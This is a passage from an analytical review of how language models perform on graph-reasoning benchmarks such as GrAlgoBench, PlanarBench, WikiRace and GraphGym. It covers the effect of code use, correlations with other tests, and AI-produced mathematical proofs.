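Rameshkumar and colleagues suggest that the collapse happens because models can't go beyond the complexity typical of their training data. The match between the complexity of real graphs and the range models can handle is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't have access to the training data, so they couldn't test it directly.

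They also took short, medium and long real proofs from NaturalProofs and changed one line in each, for example by reversing an inequality or removing a negation. They then asked the reasoning models whether the proof was correct and, if not, which line was wrong. Accuracy again dropped abruptly as proofs got longer.

This test is closer to ordinary mathematics, but it measures checking rather than search, because the proof already supplies every step. Some decline with proof length is inevitable for any imperfect checker. One that wrongly objected to 1% of sound lines would correctly accept 85% of 16-line proofs but only 37% of 100-line ones. The models did sometimes report errors in unaltered proofs, and Rameshkumar and colleagues attribute this to both noise in the data set and mistakes by the models.

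### Do models that are good at graphs do well elsewhere?

If graph problems and other reasoning draw on the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Zhang and colleagues report that models' scores on GrAlgoBench have a correlation of 0.77 with their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.60 with their scores on LongBench-v2, a test of understanding long documents. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and 0 is none.) They conclude that the skills their benchmark measures align closely with general reasoning and long-document understanding.

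Their discussion of these figures doesn't state how many models they rest on. The main GrAlgoBench results cover 24, counting a model with reasoning switched off as a separate one. This table shows roughly how uncertain the correlations would be with that number and with a smaller one:

| Correlation | 95% range with 24 models | 95% range with 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 0.77 | 0.53 to 0.90 | 0.27 to 0.94 |
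| LongBench-v2, 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.81 | −0.05 to 0.89 |

The main difficulty is that some models are better than others at almost everything, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. GrAlgoBench includes models from 7 billion parameters up to Gemini 2.5 Pro. If overall strength had a correlation of 0.88 with both graph scores and GPQA scores, and nothing else connected the two tests, their correlation with each other would be 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.77, which matches the reported figure. Any two difficult tests might produce a similar correlation.

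The higher correlation with GPQA is also odd, because Zhang and colleagues present GrAlgoBench largely as a test of reasoning over long inputs, and GPQA questions average only about 169 tokens. But with so few models, the difference between 0.77 and 0.60 could easily be chance.

Training models on graph problems is a more direct way to test whether those problems and other reasoning tasks rely on a shared ability. In these experiments, most of the gains on other tasks were small or had other possible causes.

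### Drawing a graph instead of searching it

Graph tasks don't all seem to measure the same thing, either. Nikitin and Kravchenko (2026), in *PlanarBench*, gave models an edge list and asked for a drawing made of text characters in which no two edges cross. For the edges A-B, B-C, C-D and A-D, this would do:

```
A---B
|   |
D---C
```

Each new edge can spoil a layout that worked before. The edge A-C fits across the middle, but if the list also includes B-D, that edge would cross A-C, so one node has to move inside the triangle formed by the other three.

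The 199 graphs have only 2 to 7 nodes, a size at which strong reasoning models solve most ordinary graph problems, but the best of 91 model configurations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 159.5 out of 199. Gemini 3 Pro scored 151, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 144 and GPT-5 scored 124.5. Each model had one attempt per graph, and a program checked the drawings and gave half credit for some partly correct ones.

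The results suggest that PlanarBench scores are at least loosely linked to models' other abilities. Newer models generally did better, as did larger ones within a family, and extra reasoning often helped, raising Claude Sonnet 3.7's score from 39.5 to 95.5. A general difference in strength would produce the same pattern. Nikitin and Kravchenko conclude that standard leaderboards are poor predictors of the skill PlanarBench tests. In their clearest example, Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5 by almost 20 points on PlanarBench, although it was two points behind (43 compared with 45) on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But a two-point gap on the index is little reason to expect either model to do better, and the paper gives no correlation between the index and PlanarBench across all 91 configurations.

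The number of edges predicted failure better than the number of nodes did. Its correlation with the average score was −0.85, compared with −0.47 for nodes, and was still −0.80 after controlling for the number of nodes. The choice of graphs favours this result. The number of edges runs from 1 to 12, but 190 of the 199 graphs have 5, 6 or 7 nodes, and a number that varies so little can't predict much of the difference in scores.

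Still, the effect of edges is large, and Nikitin and Kravchenko discuss what it means. More edges may be harder because a drawing has to satisfy them all at once, or simply because each edge is one more chance to slip. If a model drew each edge correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it would draw *m* edges correctly with probability *p*^*m*. They leave the question open, but their published averages allow a rough check:

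| Edges | Average score (%) | Expected if *p* stayed at 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 92 |
| 2 | 84.2 | 85 |
| 5 | 46.4 | 66 |
| 8 | 16.3 | 51 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 37 |

The scores fall far faster than a constant error rate per edge would predict. Averaging over strong and weak models can't explain this, since it would make the scores fall more slowly than predicted. So each edge gets harder to draw as the number of edges grows. This may be partly because text characters allow only a few angles for diagonal lines.

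### Finding a way through Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a real graph, with articles as nodes and links as edges. In a popular game, players try to get from one article to another by clicking links. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) turns this game into a test on 549,232 pages. At each step, the model receives the titles of the current page, the target, the pages it has visited and up to 50 linked pages, then chooses one link. It has 30 steps to reach the target. The table groups the games by the smallest number of clicks needed and gives the percentage won in each group.

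| Model | 3–4 clicks | 5–6 clicks | 7–8 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0 | 56.7 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.0 | 54.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5 | 39.3 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

The hardest level has only 100 games, too few to rank GPT-5, Opus 4.6 and R1 against each other. Every model's score clearly falls as distance increases.

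DeepSeek-R1 won 17% of Wikipedia games that needed 7 or 8 clicks, but on DeepRD it stayed accurate up to lookaheads of around 100. The number of steps therefore can't be used to compare difficulty across tasks. In DeepRD the model can see every edge, while in the Wikipedia game it sees only the links on the current page and has to use its knowledge of the world to guess where they lead. Ziomek and colleagues stress that the game is not a shortest-path search, since the model can't run a breadth-first search on a graph it hasn't seen.

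Ziomek and colleagues tried to separate knowledge from planning by asking each model, for 1,000 pairs of pages, whether one page links directly to the other. Among models without special training in reasoning, accuracy on these questions predicted success in the game fairly well. Reasoning models had win rates up to 20 percentage points higher than other models with similar knowledge. The researchers attribute the gap to better planning, though they note that judging whether a given link exists is not quite the same as thinking of pages likely to have one.

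In the 18 games examined for each model, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually headed for broad, well-connected pages first, as human players often do. Gemini described this strategy in 72% of its games and Claude in 94%. When a plan failed, however, both models often kept returning to the same pages instead of trying a new plan, even though the prompt listed the pages they had already visited.

Winning the shorter games may require little planning. Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026), in *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?*, tested older models on the full English Wikipedia with a limit of 100 steps. They also tested a simple program that always follows the link whose description is closest in meaning to the target's. Many versions of this program won about as often as the largest open models without reasoning. Even a method that counted shared words did well.

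Nine people played 109 games for comparison. The best models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 70B, won about as often as the people, and no model won significantly more often. But the people needed fewer clicks. The models' extra clicks, unlike the people's, followed the pattern that would result if every additional click had the same chance of reaching the target, as if the models made no progress in between. The comparison is rough because the people reported their own results and had ten minutes per game instead of a limit on steps.

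### What changes when the model can write code?

Some of the worst graph scores rise to almost 100% when the model is allowed to write and run a program. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three GrAlgoBench tasks. The table gives pass@k with and without code on graphs of 121 to 160 nodes.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest triangle | 60.0 → 92.0 | 86.7 → 90.0 | 86.7 → 99.0 |
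| Nodes within *k* steps | 36.0 → 96.7 | 43.3 → 100 | 26.7 → 100 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 0 → 88.0 | 0 → 92.0 | 0 → 100 |

The spanning-tree results help to locate the failure. To solve these problems with a program, GPT-5-mini had to copy the graph from the prompt into its code. A spanning tree uses roughly a third of the edges in these graphs, so a few missing edges would often change the answer. The model got the right weight every time, so it must have copied the graph almost perfectly. It could also give a correct procedure for finding a spanning tree, but it couldn't carry out that procedure on a graph of that size without running a program. Lookup mistakes may still be part of the problem, though, because copying edges in order is easier than finding the right one in the middle of a calculation.

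GraphGym shows what remains difficult once a program does the calculation. Wang and colleagues compared three conditions: no code, code with the graph in the prompt, and code with the graph in a separate file. They also disguised some questions as everyday stories that never mention a graph. These are average percentages of exactly correct answers:

| | No code | Code, graph in prompt | Code, graph in file |
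|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes | 66.7 | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| 100 nodes | 38.8 | 52.3 | 74.3 |
| 1,000 nodes | 19.8 | 23.1 | 71.4 |
| 10,000 nodes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 46.3 |
| One task | 39.6 | 48.9 | 74.1 |
| Four tasks combined | 25.1 | 31.9 | 52.9 |
| Stated in graph terms | 34.8 | 43.0 | 69.1 |
| Disguised as a story | 33.0 | 40.8 | 65.7 |

When models get the graph in a file, its size hardly affects their scores up to 1,000 nodes. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the drop on larger graphs to programs that ran out of time or memory. Disguising the question as a story lowers scores by only a few points, so models usually recognize the graph problem. Combining four tasks lowers scores by 21 points even with a file, which suggests that working out what to compute is still hard for models.

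The score in the middle column falls from 77.9% for 10 nodes to 23.1% for 1,000. This is surprising, because the score covers only the part of the program that solves the problem, and the right program is much the same for both sizes. The long prompt itself must have lowered the score, either by distracting the model or by exceeding what it could read. When the models also had to copy the graph correctly, their average score fell from 39.0% to 24.5%.

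Researchers disagree about what a score means when the model can use code. Zhang and colleagues object that the code handles the hardest parts, remembering the graph and executing the algorithm, so the test no longer directly measures the model's own reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that these tests measure further abilities, such as understanding the problem, turning it into a computation and using tools well.

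Which view is more convincing depends on the task. NetworkX has a function for minimum spanning trees, so a model with code only has to recognize the problem, copy the graph and call the function. A library function is often not enough for the graph problems that GraphGym takes from LeetCode, and the model then has to design a method. On graphs of 10 nodes, strong models with code scored 97.8% on the classical tasks but between 72.5% and 85.0% on the LeetCode ones. Reading such a small graph is easy, so most of the remaining mistakes were probably in designing the method, which is reasoning in the ordinary sense.

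Failures without code are therefore weak evidence of what a model can achieve on problems that a program can solve. They matter more when the steps are hard to turn into a program, as in a long legal argument. Partly for this reason, Rameshkumar and colleagues wrote DeepRD's proof questions in everyday language. But their sentences are so regular that a model that can write code could probably turn them into a list of edges.

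### AI's mathematical results

The strongest evidence against the argument from failure comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how hard certain formulas are to compute. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers in much the same way as the determinant. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains that the determinant can be computed efficiently, but that the proofs show the work needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step.

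Another result that Aaronson describes is even closer to the graph tests. Khanna, Putterman and Song published a method that finds minimum spanning trees in time proportional to the size of the graph, without random choices. Computer scientists had looked for one for decades. The researchers write that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they then verified and simplified them. Yet without code, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, couldn't find the weight of a single spanning tree on 121 to 160 nodes, so inventing an algorithm and executing one by hand are evidently different skills.

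These results show that AI systems can do some of the hardest reasoning, but the graph studies tested different systems. According to 张 (2026), in the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, Anthropic attributes its VP ≠ VNP proof to an internal research version of Claude. Aaronson notes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model also solved ten other open problems. Such models may have overcome the limits that earlier ones showed on deep graphs, or those limits may not matter much for research. Finding out which would require testing the same model on both kinds of problem.

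There is a little evidence of that kind. Zhang and colleagues cite GPT-5's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for school students, and PlanarBench and the Wikipedia test also included GPT-5. The reference sites jc-aiwiki and Agentpedia list results for two later Claude models on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs, and on the breadth-first search task in Graphwalks.

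| Model | Mathematics | Graph tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025: 94.3 | PlanarBench: 63; Wikipedia, 7–8 clicks: 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | USAMO 2026: 96.7 | Graphwalks search, 256,000 tokens: 85.9; 1 million tokens: 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | USAMO 2026: 99.8 | Graphwalks search, 256,000 tokens: 91.1; 1 million tokens: 79.4 |

Mythos 5 was almost perfect at olympiad proofs but lost about a fifth of the available score when searching a graph that filled a million tokens. It scored 97.5 on the Graphwalks task of finding a node's parents in prompts of the same length, so reading the edge list was not the main obstacle. Finding parents takes one step, while the search can take several, each of which may involve many nodes.

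The model made mistakes in a very large graph search but was not weak at proofs, so a low score on such a search is not enough to conclude that a model reasons badly. The comparison is limited, because 79.4 is not a very low score and no olympiad problem is a million tokens long.
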